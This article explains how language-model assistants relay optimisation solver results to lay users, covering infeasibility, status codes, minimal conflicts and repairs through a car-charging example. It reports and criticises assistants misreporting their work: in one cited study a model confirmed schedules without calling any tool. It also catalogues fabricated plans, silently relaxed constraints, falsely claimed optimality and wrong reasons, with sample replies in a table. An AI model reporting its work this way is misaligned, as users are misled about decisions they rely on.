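# How conversational assistants report an optimiser's results to lay users: impossible requests, best values and trade-offs

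## What does an assistant in front of an optimiser do?

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the best decision that meets a set of stated requirements, such as the cheapest delivery route or the timetable with the fewest clashes. Programs called solvers or optimisers do this search, and they can often prove that no better decision exists or that no decision meets all the requirements. But a solver needs the problem stated in equations, which most people with a decision to make do not write. In recent years developers have therefore placed assistants built on large language models, programs trained on text that read and write ordinary language, between the user and the solver. The user types a request, and the assistant puts it into mathematical form for the solver and then describes the result in conversation. The user sees only this description and usually cannot compare it with the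 solver's output.

Such assistants already help with everyday and professional decisions. *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) describes a chat tool for scheduling meetings that turns an organiser's preferences into requirements, from which a solver suggests times. The survey *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026) covers trip planners in which a language model translates the traveller's request and a solver or automated planner computes the itinerary. *Large Language Model Interface for Home Energy Management Systems* (Michelon, Zhou and Morstyn, 2025) presents a system in which householders describe their cars, working hours and preferred temperatures in their own words, and an optimiser then schedules heating and charging for the lowest bill. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's planners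 ask what a change to the deployment of servers would cost, a solver computes the answer and a language model words it. People also take such problems to general-purpose chatbots, which can already set up an optimisation problem, run the code and interpret the results, as *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) notes.

### Variables, constraints and an objective

Suppose a car needs 40 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy by morning. Its charger supplies 7 kW, or 7 kWh per hour. Electricity costs 10p per kWh in four cheap hours of the night and 30p in six expensive ones. The owner wants to spend at most £5.

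The quantities a solver is free to choose are the decision variables. Two will do here: x, the energy the car takes in the cheap hours, and y, the energy it takes in the dear hours. A constraint is a requirement that every acceptable plan must meet. The charger can supply at most 28 kWh in the cheap hours and 42 kWh in the dear ones, the two amounts must come to at least 40 kWh, and the bill must stay within £5. The objective is the number the solver minimises or maximises, in this case the cost in pence. Variables, constraints and objective together make up the formulation:

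- minimise 10x + 30y
- charge: x + y ≥ 40
- cheap hours: 0 ≤ x ≤ 28
- dear hours: 0 ≤ y ≤ 42
- budget: 10x + 30y ≤ 500

Without the budget, the cheapest plan fills the cheap hours completely (28 kWh for £2.80) and takes the other 12 kWh at the higher rate (£3.60), for a total of £6.40. No full charge can cost less. The cost in pence, 10x + 30y, equals 10(x + y) + 20y. The sum x + y is at least 40, and y is at least 12 because the cheap hours supply at most 28 kWh, so the cost is at least 400 + 240 = 640 pence. With the budget included, no values of x and y satisfy every constraint. The constraints are then infeasible, and the solver returns a status indicating this instead of a plan.

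A plan may not break hard constraints like these, but it may break a soft constraint and incur a penalty. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) schedules charging for many cars at once, in 96 quarter-hour slots, under a cap on the power the whole site can draw. A car may leave with less energy than its driver requested, but each missing kWh adds a penalty of a million dollars to the objective. A shortage of charging capacity therefore leads to a plan with a shortfall instead of making the problem infeasible. Over 20 days of records from a real charging site, the optimal plans left an average of 27.8 kWh a day undelivered and fully served only 71% of charging sessions.

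What the assistant can report therefore depends on which constraints are hard and which are soft. If the single-car formulation keeps the £5 limit hard and makes the 40 kWh target soft, with a similarly heavy penalty, the solver returns a plan that buys 28 kWh at the cheap rate and spends the remaining £2.20 at the higher rate, for a total of about 35.3 kWh. Whether the owner learns about the missing 4.7 kWh depends on how the assistant words the result.

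Variables can also be yes-or-no choices, and an objective can combine several goals. Drossman and colleagues use a simplified version of a real problem in San Francisco, in which ten schools each need one of three start times. Each pairing of a school with a time is a variable that equals one or zero, and the only hard constraint is that every school gets exactly one time. The objective balances the number of pupils starting at once, which drives bus costs, against how far schools move from their present hours. Even this small case has 59,049 possible timetables, far too many for a parent or head teacher to look through.

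### From request to report

An assistant in front of an optimiser draws out the user's request, formulates it as an optimisation problem, runs the solver and then reports the result.

Working out what a user wants takes effort because people do not describe decisions in the form a solver needs. A parent in the San Francisco case thinks "my kid's school shouldn't start before 8:30", which could be a hard constraint or a strong preference. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give the example of a planner who asks whether a factory could be used "better", which might mean lower costs, higher throughput or steadier throughput. Each reading leads to a different plan.

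Users also leave out numbers, often without knowing that the numbers matter. An assistant that lacks a value can ask for it, stop, or guess. Guessing is dangerous because the solver will run on a wrong number just as it would on the right one. If the car's owner forgets to mention 40 kWh and the assistant assumes 30, the cheapest plan costs £3.40, which is within budget, but the plan is wrong for that car. In *SAILOR*, Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026) tested a system that spots numbers a language model has supplied itself and asks the user about them, giving priority to those that seem to affect the result most. They hid values in 1,723 benchmark problems and had a simulated user reveal the exact figure whenever the system asked. The system still reached the right objective value in only 27.0% to 87.6% of cases, depending on the set of problems. Much of the loss came from translating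 the problems into mathematics. On the sets where the researchers tried a weaker translating model, the success rate fell by between 27.8 and 54.8 percentage points.

Several rounds of conversation help users get a better schedule, partly because people find out what they want by looking at proposals. In nearly 3,500 simulated conversations about the school timetable, Drossman and colleagues found that the user got the best available schedule 65% of the time after a full conversation and 17% of the time after a single exchange, even when the user tried to state every preference at the start. Language models played the users, so the percentages may not carry over to real parents and head teachers.

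*CRAFT* (2026), a paper on route planning, distinguishes two ways for an assistant to formulate a request. The language model can fill in a structured form for a separate program that handles a fixed list of constraints, or it can write the logic as computer code. The form is safer but narrower. A wish that the form has no field for never reaches the solver, and unless the assistant mentions this, the user will assume that the plan respects it. Code can express nearly any request, but it can contain mistakes that are hard to detect. Drossman and colleagues also tried a middle course, in which the language model could alter the school problem only through four prepared operations: fix or forbid a start time, change the weight on a goal, cap a goal, or remove a constraint. Each operation leaves a valid formulation, but it can still be the wrong one for the user. If it is, the solver correctly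 solves the wrong problem, and comparing the report with the solver's output will not reveal the error.

The solving step often means more than one run. *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) sorts practitioners' questions into five groups: how to repair an infeasible problem, what the plan contains, how sensitive the result is to small changes, what would happen after a larger change, and why the plan does not do something else. Most of these questions need a new computation. To explain why a plan includes neither a boiler nor a furnace, the system adds a constraint that forces in at least one of them and solves again. The lowest cost rises from $0.673 million to $1.329 million, which explains why the plan leaves both out. Similarly, in the car example, a status of "infeasible" does not include the figure of £6.40, which the assistant learns only by running the solver again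 without the budget.

In the reporting step, the assistant turns the solver's output, typically a status and a table of values, into sentences. Some designs first convert the raw values into readable form, so that the language model receives a school's name and start time instead of an expression such as x₃,₂ = 1. Either way, the language model writes the final text, and as Rojas and colleagues point out, readers can't tell from the wording whether the solver computed a number or the model made it up.

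### Who chooses the plan

In the assistants described so far, a solver chooses the plan and the language model relays it. Other assistants leave the choice to the language model and use tools only to fetch data and check details. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) sorts existing travel planners the same way, into solver-based and model-based ones. Some systems combine the two approaches, such as Google's trip planner, in which a language model drafts the itinerary and an algorithm corrects it.

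Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*, studied a model-based assistant. Its language model looks up half-hourly electricity prices, calls a tool that lists cheap time windows, and then sets the start times for the washing machine, the dishwasher and the car itself. The researchers used an optimiser only afterwards, to score the results. The assistant works well on ordinary days. With structured tool calls, four of the five language models tested had a median cost equal to the optimum, and the fifth missed it by 0.01%. In one case with no room for error, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both stated the 06:30 deadline correctly but then set a start time half an hour too late.

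Results get much worse when the language model also has no tools. Rojas and colleagues gave the same car-charging days to language models that wrote the schedule unaided and to an assistant that called a solver. Unaided GPT-4o, by now an old model, left 209 kWh a day undelivered, compared with 27.8 kWh for the solver. Its bill was lower, at $95 a day compared with $101, only because it charged the cars less. The assistant matched the solver's results on every measure on all 20 days.

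Evidence about reporting comes both from assistants that relay a solver's result and from language models that choose the plan themselves, and findings about one design do not always apply to the other. An assistant that announces a plan after the solver has returned "infeasible" has contradicted a result it had, whereas a model that chose the plan itself may have failed to notice the conflict. Either way, the user gets a plan that does not work, but the relaying assistant needs a check on its wording, and the model that plans for itself needs a check on the plan.

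### Faithful reports and the ways to miss them

A faithful report states what the solver established, adds nothing to it, and omits nothing that would change the user's choice. Engineering papers set standards similar to the first two conditions. Rojas and colleagues allow an assistant to report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed an explicit check. If the check fails, the assistant must say so and not "fabricate, extrapolate, or silently repair the answer". *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) applies a similar standard to explanations of satellite schedules. Every claim must correspond to something checkable in the formulation, and the reasons for a rejection must be true, free of padding and jointly sufficient. A language model may rephrase or reorder the reasons but may not add to them. The third condition is harder to apply because it depends on the user. A car's owner, for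 example, needs to know that the car will leave with less charge than requested, but not which solver ran.

The worst departure is the fabricated plan, a plan or value that no tool returned. Jonah and colleagues found one version of it when they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write its actions as plain text instead of structured calls. Half of its runs on the three-appliance task failed. It did worse when asked to schedule a single appliance, and in 89% of those failures it confirmed a schedule without having called any tool. The user would have read a normal confirmation, but the dishwasher would not have run.

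In silent relaxation, the assistant loosens or drops one of the user's constraints, finds a plan for the easier problem and presents it as the answer to the original one. An impossible request leaves no way forward except loosening a constraint, but the user should make that decision. Under the rules of *Trip+* (2026), a benchmark for travel assistants, a budget the user has stated is a hard constraint, and when a new requirement conflicts with earlier ones, the assistant asks the user which of them to relax.

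An assistant can report wrong numbers even when the optimiser has solved the problem correctly. *OptArgus* (2026), which catalogues errors in optimisation code written by language models, lists misreported objective values, results left over from an earlier run, and auxiliary quantities displayed as if they were the decision. In the car example, an assistant might report the 12 kWh of expensive electricity as the whole charge.

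Wrong reasons are harder to notice. A report may leave out one of several requirements that conflict only in combination, or name a plausible factor that had nothing to do with the outcome. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) gives an example from a university degree planner. When a language model was asked directly why a programming course was not in the third semester, it answered that putting it there would break the prerequisites of other courses. The model had assumed this placement was impossible without checking, but the course could have gone in the third semester.

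The last error is calling a plan the best when the solver has not proved it. A solver that runs out of time may have found a good plan without ruling out a better one. A related error is reporting a run as optimal when it never reached a solution, which Rojas and colleagues identify as the most damaging way to misstate a solver's status.

Here are four replies that the owner of the car might receive.

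| Reply | Measured against the solver |
|---|---|
| "A 40 kWh charge can't be done for £5 tonight. Only 28 kWh fits into the cheap hours, so the lowest possible cost is £6.40. For £5 the car would get about 35 kWh. Would you rather pay more or take less?" | Faithful. It rests on three runs: one with every constraint, one without the budget, and one that finds the largest charge £5 can buy. |
| "All set. Your car will be full by morning for £4.90." | Fabricated plan. No run returned it, and no full charge costs less than £6.40. |
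| "Your car will charge overnight for £5.00." | Silent relaxation. The plan exists, but it delivers 35.3 kWh and the 40 kWh requirement has gone. |
| "That isn't possible, because your charger can't deliver 40 kWh in one night." | Missing reason, with a false one in its place. The charger can deliver 70 kWh; the reply never mentions the budget. |

An owner who believes the last reply might leave the car plugged in for longer. With extra hours at 30p, the cheapest full charge would still cost £6.40, but a fifth cheap hour would bring it down to exactly £5. The silent relaxation is harder to catch because its only number is correct. It would pass a check that only compares the figures in the reply with the solver's output, and the owner would find out while driving that the battery was 4.7 kWh short.

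## What can a solver establish when no plan meets every requirement?

A solver that stops without a plan may have proved that no plan exists, or it may have run out of time. An assistant's reply has to distinguish the two cases. The solver's status code records how the run ended. Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, lists 19 codes in *Optimization Status Codes*, but five situations matter most to a lay user.

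| How the run ended | What the solver has established | What an assistant may say |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | This plan meets every constraint and no plan has a better objective value, within small numerical tolerances. | "The cheapest full charge costs £6.40." |
| Infeasible | No plan meets every constraint in the formulation. | "No plan can deliver 40 kWh for £5 tonight." |
| Infeasible or unbounded | Either no plan exists or the objective can improve without limit. The solver has not worked out which. | "Something in this problem doesn't add up. I'll run another check before I tell you what." |
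| Time limit, with a plan | This plan meets every constraint. A better one may exist. | "This timetable meets all your requirements, but I can't promise it's the best one." |
| Time limit, without a plan | Nothing about whether a plan exists. | "I haven't found a timetable yet. There may still be one." |

Running out of time does not prove that a request is impossible. The car problem takes an instant to solve, but a large timetable full of yes-or-no choices can take hours, and the solver may find a plan a minute after the limit. If an assistant reports a time-out as "that can't be done", the user may give up a requirement for no reason. The assistant should instead say that the search was too short to settle the question, and perhaps offer to continue it.

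Software between the solver and the assistant can blur this difference. JuMP's *Solutions*, part of the manual for an open-source modelling toolkit, lists the same time-limit code for runs with and without a plan. An assistant needs other fields, such as the number of results, to tell whether there is a plan to describe. The blog post *Solve status* (2021) tested CVXR, a package that passes problems from the programming language R to a solver. When time ran out before the solver had any plan, CVXR returned "unbounded". When time ran out after the solver had found a plan, it returned both "optimal" and "optimal_inaccurate". An assistant that repeated that version's output exactly could have misled the user, though later versions may behave better.

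"Infeasible" can also have a weaker meaning. Solvers for problems with curved relationships, such as a battery that charges more slowly as it fills, often search only near a starting point. Pyomo, another modelling toolkit, therefore has one code for proven infeasibility and another, "locallyInfeasible", for when the solver found no plan but could not prove that none exists. For the user, the second code means the same as a time-out without a plan.

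When a solver returns "infeasible or unbounded", the assistant needs another run before it can say anything definite. Gurobi's documentation gives a setting to change before that run so that the solver can tell the two cases apart. An unbounded objective usually means something is missing from the formulation, such as a cap on sales, without which profit can grow forever. The car example is an exception because an electricity bill made up of positive prices and amounts cannot fall below zero, so the problem would have to be infeasible.

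### What the proof rests on

Thirty times the charging requirement minus twenty times the cheap-hours limit gives 10x + 30y ≥ 640, so a full charge costs at least £6.40. The budget requires 10x + 30y ≤ 500, so no plan can meet all three requirements. For linear problems like this one, solvers can return the multipliers as an infeasibility certificate, and a few lines of arithmetic then confirm that no plan works, without relying on the solver.

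Problems with yes-or-no variables rarely allow such a short check. The solver splits the possibilities into cases, often thousands, and rules out each one. According to JuMP's manual, it typically returns no certificate with its result, so an assistant has to trust the solver's report that the problem is infeasible.

That trust is mostly justified, but solvers have bugs. Zhou, Xu and Sun (2026), in *Validating Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers*, generated small random problems whose feasibility they knew in advance. To build a feasible one, for example, they picked a solution and then added only constraints that it satisfied. They tested five widely used solvers and found 67 confirmed bugs, 35 of which were soundness errors, such as a wrong verdict on feasibility or an invalid solution. In one case, Gurobi reported that a problem with two variables and six constraints was infeasible, although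 it had a solution. Developers have fixed 54 of the bugs, including that one. The researchers were trying to break the solvers, so the count is a poor guide to how often an ordinary request gets a wrong verdict.

Rounding can also affect the answer. In *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, Fischetti (2026) discusses a benchmark problem that needs whole numbers a, b and c with 0.9a + b = c. The values 60, 3 and 57 fit. But a computer stores 0.9 as the nearest binary fraction, and with that fraction no permitted whole numbers fit exactly. Solvers avoid wrongly reporting that no solution exists by accepting tiny violations, and here the violation is about a millionth of a billionth. This is unlikely to matter for a car charger, because such a small fraction of a kilowatt-hour makes no practical difference.

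A household is more likely to be misled by a mistake in the formulation. Suppose the owner had offered £7, which is enough for a full charge, but the assistant entered 7 in a formulation that counts pence. The solver would correctly report that the constraints were infeasible, and the assistant would wrongly tell the owner that £7 was too little. Default settings can cause the same kind of error. Gurobi gives every variable a lower limit of zero unless the formulation sets another, so a model that represents power fed back from a battery as a negative amount may be infeasible even when a workable plan exists.

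### Finding the requirements that clash

An owner who hears only "infeasible" doesn't know what to change. The solver can then help by computing a minimal conflict, which is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but can if any one of them is removed. Optimisation researchers call this an irreducible infeasible subset or subsystem (IIS), and logic researchers call it a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS).

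The deletion filter is a simple way to compute one. *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization* (Chinneck, 2007) traces it to work by Dravnieks in 1989. The program removes one constraint and tests whether a plan can meet the rest. If a plan can, the constraint is needed for the conflict, and the program puts it back. If no plan can, the constraint stays out for good. The program repeats this for each constraint in turn. On the car problem this takes four tests.

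| Constraint taken out | Can a plan meet the rest? | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of at least 40 kWh | Yes. The car can take nothing. | Goes back in |
| Cheap-hours limit of 28 kWh | Yes. 40 kWh at 10p costs £4. | Goes back in |
| Dear-hours limit of 42 kWh | No. A full charge still costs at least £6.40. | Stays out |
| Budget of £5 | Yes. 28 cheap and 12 dear kWh cost £6.40. | Goes back in |

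The minimal conflict is therefore the 40 kWh need, the £5 budget and the 28 kWh cheap-hours limit. The dear-hours limit is not part of it, because being able to buy more electricity at 30p would not help.

"Your budget is too low" would be an incomplete explanation. A larger budget would solve the problem, but so would a smaller charge or more cheap electricity, and the £5 limit is a problem only in combination with the other requirements. An owner who hears only about the budget may pay the extra £1.40 without learning that £5 buys 35.3 kWh, which might be enough for tomorrow's journey. There is no mathematical reason to blame one requirement in a minimal conflict more than the others, so an assistant that singles one out is assuming what the user is willing to change.

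Some constraints in a conflict are facts rather than wishes, and it may be reasonable to treat these differently. Gurobi recommends separating the parts of a model that the user can act on from those that are fixed, either when reading a conflict or when computing it. If the search takes the charger and the tariff as given, the conflict shrinks to two requests, 40 kWh and £5. The assistant can then give a short and accurate reason: "On your tariff, £5 won't buy 40 kWh." This leaves out the possibility of a tariff with a fifth cheap hour, so the assistant should be sure that the facts it treats as fixed really are.

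Minimal conflicts can still be far too long to read out. Chinneck shows one, from a network problem, that consists of 22 balance equations and five limits. Adding the equations together reduces them to one and makes the conflict easy to see, because four flows that must total at least 60,342 units can total at most 53,886. A list of all 27 constraints would be correct but almost useless to a lay reader. The summed version is much better, but it takes an extra calculation, and a language model could easily make a mistake if it tried to summarise the 22 equations without calculating their sum.

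The filter also takes longer on problems with yes-or-no variables, since every test is a full search. If a test runs out of time, it remains unclear whether the constraint belongs to the conflict. Chinneck advises keeping the constraint and marking it as dubious. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes an open-source solver with a faster mode that returns an infeasible set with no guarantee that every member is needed. An assistant working from such a set might name a requirement that has nothing to do with the conflict, so the solver's output should show whether the set carries that guarantee.

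### More than one conflict

Suppose the same household also wants the dishwasher to start no earlier than 11 pm and finish by 1 am, but its cycle takes three hours. The £5 budget covers only the car. The request now contains two minimal conflicts with no constraint in common. One consists of the three car constraints, and the other consists of the dishwasher's start time, cycle length and finish time.

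The deletion filter returns only one of these conflicts. If it tests the car's constraints first, the dishwasher conflict keeps the problem infeasible each time one is removed, so the filter discards all of them and returns the dishwasher conflict. If it tests the dishwasher's constraints first, it returns the car conflict. The conflict the household hears about would therefore depend on the order in which the assistant happened to write down the requirements.

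An assistant that calls the dishwasher "the reason" overstates what the solver has found. If the owner agrees to let the dishwasher run until 2 am, the next attempt is infeasible too, this time because of the car. Chinneck describes the standard procedure as a cycle of isolating a conflict, repairing it, and starting again if the problem is still infeasible. The assistant can either call the conflict "one reason" or run the cycle to the end before replying. Running it to the end saves the user from agreeing to one sacrifice after another without knowing how many remain.

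Conflicts may also overlap. Suppose, dishwasher aside, that the car's owner refuses to buy any electricity at 30p. The 40 kWh need and the 28 kWh cheap-hours limit now clash with the budget and, separately, with this refusal. Raising the budget to £6.40 no longer helps, because the extra money could only buy electricity the owner refuses.

When several conflicts exist, the solver may not return the smallest. The conflict it returns is "minimal" only in the sense that every member is necessary for the conflict. Plain-language explanations can easily lose this distinction. For example, the documentation for Gurobi's *Explainer*, an assistant for people who build optimisation models, calls an IIS "the smallest subset" that is infeasible, while Gurobi's support pages warn that smaller ones may exist. Finding the smallest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Fischetti's method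 established the smallest size, through matching upper and lower bounds, for about half of 30 benchmark problems.

Searching for the smallest conflict may not bring much benefit. Fischetti cites experiments by Lera-Leri and colleagues (2025) on auction and scheduling problems, in which the smallest conflict was more than two constraints smaller than the one from a commercial solver in only 7% of cases. Finding it took about 10,000 times as long. At least on problems like those, it seems better for a conversational assistant to report a conflict that the solver finds quickly and say that there may be others.

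### Sets of requirements to give up

A conflict explains why a request failed, but a user who asks what to give up needs a correction set, which is a set of constraints whose removal makes a plan possible. The set is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match clash in the evening, so together they form the only minimal conflict. Dropping either one makes a plan possible, so there are two minimal correction sets, dinner alone and the match alone.

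A correction set must contain at least one constraint from every conflict, since any conflict left intact would still make the problem infeasible. Such a set is called a hitting set of the conflicts, and the minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets. The relation also holds in reverse. As *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization (extended algorithms and examples)* (2023) states, the minimal conflicts are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal correction sets.

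For the car alone, there are three minimal correction sets, each containing one constraint: the charging requirement, the cheap-hours limit or the budget. With the dishwasher added, there are nine, each pairing one constraint from the car with one from the dishwasher. If the charger, the tariff and the cycle length cannot change, four pairs remain, each combining the charging requirement or the budget with the dishwasher's start or finish time.

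The owner who refuses 30p electricity has three options, which differ in how many constraints they give up. Dropping either the charging requirement or the cheap-hours limit resolves both conflicts. The owner can also drop the budget and the refusal together. This option is still minimal, because dropping only one of the two isn't enough. An assistant that listed only the options with the fewest constraints would leave it out, although many owners might prefer it to a car that isn't fully charged.

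Fouilhé and colleagues note that the number of conflicts and the number of correction sets can both grow exponentially with the number of goals, so listing them all soon becomes impossible. For example, ten separate conflicts of three constraints each would have 59,049 minimal correction sets. In any sizeable problem, a person or a program has to select the few that the user hears about.

### How far a requirement has to move

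People seldom want to abandon a requirement completely, and neither a conflict nor a correction set gives the distance it would have to move. Dominguez Velad, in *Diagnose infeasibility*, shows this with a diet problem in which a shopper must buy between 2 and 10 units of each of eight foods. The solver's conflict contains the minimum for vitamin B2, the maximum for sodium and seven purchase limits. From this the tutorial concludes that the shopper might have to accept less B2, more sodium or both, and that only further runs would show how much. (The tutorial's text counts the seven limits as five lower and two upper, while the output it explains has six and one. People also make mistakes when they put a solver's results into words.)

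The amounts come from a feasibility relaxation. It gives each constraint a slack variable, the amount by which a plan may break it, and then makes the total slack as small as possible. For constraints of the form aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, where x stands for all the decision variables, the relaxed problem is:

- minimise w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ
- subject to aᵢ·x − sᵢ ≤ bᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0 for every constraint i

Each weight w is the penalty for breaking that constraint, which Gurobi's *GRBModel.FeasRelax()* describes as the "cost per unit violation". A constraint that must not be broken gets no slack.

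For the car, let r be the extra budget in pence, d the missing charge in kWh and k the additional cheap capacity in kWh. The relaxed constraints are:

- charge: x + y ≥ 40 − d
- cheap hours: 0 ≤ x ≤ 28 + k
- dear hours: 0 ≤ y ≤ 42
- budget: 10x + 30y ≤ 500 + r

The multipliers from the impossibility proof now give every possible repair at once. Thirty times the charging requirement minus twenty times the cheap-hours limit shows that the bill is at least 30(40 − d) − 20(28 + k), and this must not exceed 500 + r. Rearranged, the condition is

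r + 30d + 20k ≥ 140.

The owner can make a plan possible with just one change, by adding £1.40 to the budget, accepting 4.67 kWh less charge, or finding another 7 kWh of cheap capacity, which is one more cheap hour. Smaller changes can also be combined, such as adding 70p to the budget and accepting 2.33 kWh less charge.

### Why "the smallest change" depends on the units

The solver can choose a repair, but whether that repair is the smallest change depends on the units. With equal weights, the relaxation minimises the sum of the three numbers, and no mixture of repairs gives a smaller sum than the best single repair. Because the sum adds money to energy, a change of units can change which repair the solver chooses.

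| Units for money, charge and cheap capacity | More budget | Less charge | More cheap capacity | "Smallest change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pounds, kWh, kWh | 1.40 | 4.67 | 7 | More budget |
| Pence, kWh, kWh | 140 | 4.67 | 7 | Less charge |
| Pounds, kWh, hours | 1.40 | 4.67 | 1 | One more cheap hour |

The physical situation is the same in every row. If the bill is measured in pounds, the solver treats a missing kilowatt-hour as no worse than an extra pound, and if it is measured in pence, as no worse than an extra penny. Most owners would reject both comparisons if they saw them, but neither is visible when the assistant writes "the smallest change is to charge 4.67 kWh less".

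Weights can express a real preference if somebody supplies it. Here, the choice is between adding £1.40 to the budget and accepting 4.67 kWh less charge, which works out at 30p per kWh. An owner who would pay more than that for each missing kilowatt-hour should raise the budget; otherwise, they should accept the smaller charge. An assistant could ask how much the owner would pay per kilowatt-hour, or offer both repairs and let the owner pick.

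Other ways of measuring the change lead to other answers. Gurobi's *Infeasibility Analysis* offers the sum of the violations, the sum of their squares and the number of broken constraints. Squaring penalises large changes more, so it tends to spread the change across constraints. If only the budget and the charge can move and money is in pounds, using squares raises the budget by about £1.28 and lowers the charge by 0.39 kWh. Counting broken constraints produces a three-way tie in the car problem, because each single repair breaks one constraint, and the solver may return any of the three.

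Drawing up a plan that breaks the fewest constraints can give a very different result from minimising the total violation. In one test problem in Chinneck's tutorial, removing a single constraint makes a plan possible, but minimising the total violation produced a plan that breaks 212 constraints by smaller amounts. A user who is told about "the smallest change" may not know which of these is meant.

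For large models, Gurobi's support pages recommend minimising the number of broken constraints because this usually takes less computing than finding a conflict. But this doesn't limit how badly a plan breaks a constraint. Gurobi also has an option that first finds the smallest number of violations and then returns to the original objective, which in the car problem is the lowest bill. If every constraint in that problem can be relaxed, the resulting plan drops the charging requirement and buys no electricity, for £0. An assistant could truthfully report that this plan breaks only one of the owner's requirements, even though the car would not charge at all.

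Gurobi suggests treating preferences as soft constraints from the start, so that the solver minimises violations before optimising the original objective. The result then includes the size of each shortfall, which the assistant can report exactly. Someone still has to decide which shortfall matters more. If the car's formulation ranks the full charge above the budget, the solver returns a plan costing £6.40. If it ranks the budget first, the solver returns a plan that delivers 35.3 kWh for £5.

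## How do assistants turn a conflict into advice?

For the car that needs 40 kWh on a £5 budget, the solver can return the constraints x + y ≥ 40, x ≤ 28 and 10x + 30y ≤ 500 as a minimal conflict. The owner needs to hear something more like "another £1.40 would do it". To produce that advice, the assistant has to attach everyday names to the algebra, work out which requirements the owner might change, calculate how much they would have to change, and put the result into words. Existing assistants differ mainly in which of these steps they leave to a language model and in who chooses the requirement to change.

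### From a conflict to a repair in OptiChat

Researchers at Purdue University built OptiChat for people who use an optimisation model at work but did not write it, such as logistics coordinators. An expert supplies the model as code, and the user then asks about it in ordinary language. *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (Chen, Constante-Flores and Li, 2023) described a first version, which dealt only with infeasible models. The later version by Chen and colleagues also answers questions about feasible ones. OptiChat would handle the car problem roughly as follows.

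| Step | What does the work | Result for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Find a conflict | Solver | x + y ≥ 40, x ≤ 28, 10x + 30y ≤ 500 |
| Restore the names | Dictionary prepared in advance | Charge needed, cheap-hours limit, budget |
| Explain and recommend | Language model | "A full charge costs more than £5 on this tariff. You could raise the budget or accept less charge." |
| Choose what may move | Owner | "How much more would I have to pay?" |
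| Calculate the change | Prepared function and solver | 140 |
| Report it | Language model | "You would need to raise your budget by at least £1.40." |

Names must be supplied separately because the solver returns the conflict with the numbers filled in, and nothing in "10x + 30y ≤ 500" shows that 500 is a budget in pence. OptiChat therefore has a language model write a plain description of every named part of the code before the conversation starts. This component, the illustrator, is one of seven "agents", which are separate uses of a language model with different instructions. If the optimisation model is infeasible, the illustrator also obtains a minimal conflict, explains it and recommends quantities to change.

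A coordinator then sends the user's general questions straight to the explainer, which writes the replies, and sends those that need a calculation to a technical team first. In that team, the reminder identifies the right function and the exact names to give it, and the operator runs the function. If no prepared function covers the question, the programmer writes new code and the evaluator checks it.

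OptiChat has a prepared function for four of the five types of question it recognises. The function for repairs runs a feasibility relaxation that can change only the quantities the user asked about. If an owner asks only about the budget, the repair is £1.40. If they ask about the budget and the charge together, the repair depends on the units each is measured in, because the function gives every unit of change the same weight.

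The solver calculates the size of the repair, but the language model chooses what to recommend first. In the 2023 version, its instructions favour quantities that someone could change cheaply in the real world. For example, a company can expand a storage tank, but nobody can add hours to a day. The later version's instructions say that recommended quantities must be "changeable physically in practice", and also ask for the practical consequences, such as the cost of hiring more workers. These rules are sensible, but the language model applies them from general knowledge, which is enough to rule out getting a more powerful charger by tonight but not to establish whether this owner can spare £1.40 or has a long drive tomorrow.

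The user can overrule the recommendation. If the user asks for an unpromising change, the 2023 version of OptiChat warns them about the consequences, then runs the calculation once they confirm.

Some changes are also harder to compute. If the owner asks how far the 30p price would have to fall, the solver has to find a price and an amount of electricity at the same time, and the budget constraint multiplies them together. Problems with such products can take far longer to solve, so OptiChat avoids recommending these changes and warns the user before attempting one. The calculation is easy in the car example. Charging in the cheap hours costs £2.80, which leaves £2.20 for 12 kWh, so the price would have to fall to about 18.3p. The same kind of calculation might be impractical in a factory model with thousands of variables.

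An assistant can slightly overstate a correct result. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks how far a company's maximum production capacities would have to change. The solver finds the smallest total increase, and the assistant replies that the user must raise capacity at the first facility by at least 50 units. The calculation shows that this increase is enough and that no smaller total increase in capacity would be. It doesn't rule out raising capacity at another facility instead, or changing something other than capacity.

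### How often the diagnosis is right

The 2023 paper includes a small user study of OptiChat. Eight people with no experience of repairing infeasible models and seven with experience used it on problems drawn at random from a set of 63. These problems came from altering working models to make them infeasible, for example by raising demand or adding a cost limit. The inexperienced group reported success in 88% of cases and the experienced group in 96.77%. Success was self-reported, and the study had no group of inexperienced people working without OptiChat, so it is hard to tell how much the assistant helped. Participants mostly found the explanations clear, but experienced users most often gave a neutral answer when asked whether the chatbot's mistakes were easy to correct.

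The later test was larger and did not rely on users' impressions. Chen and colleagues recruited 29 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers with at least a year's experience in optimisation, who wrote 172 questions and answers about 24 models from areas such as manufacturing, logistics and energy. The models had about 1,000 variables on average. OptiChat answered 89.7% of the diagnosis questions correctly (35 out of 39) with GPT-4.1 and with o3, both now old language models. It scored 84.6% with GPT-4o and 53.8% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. An answer counted as correct if OptiChat called the right function with the right arguments, so the score does not cover the wording of the reply.

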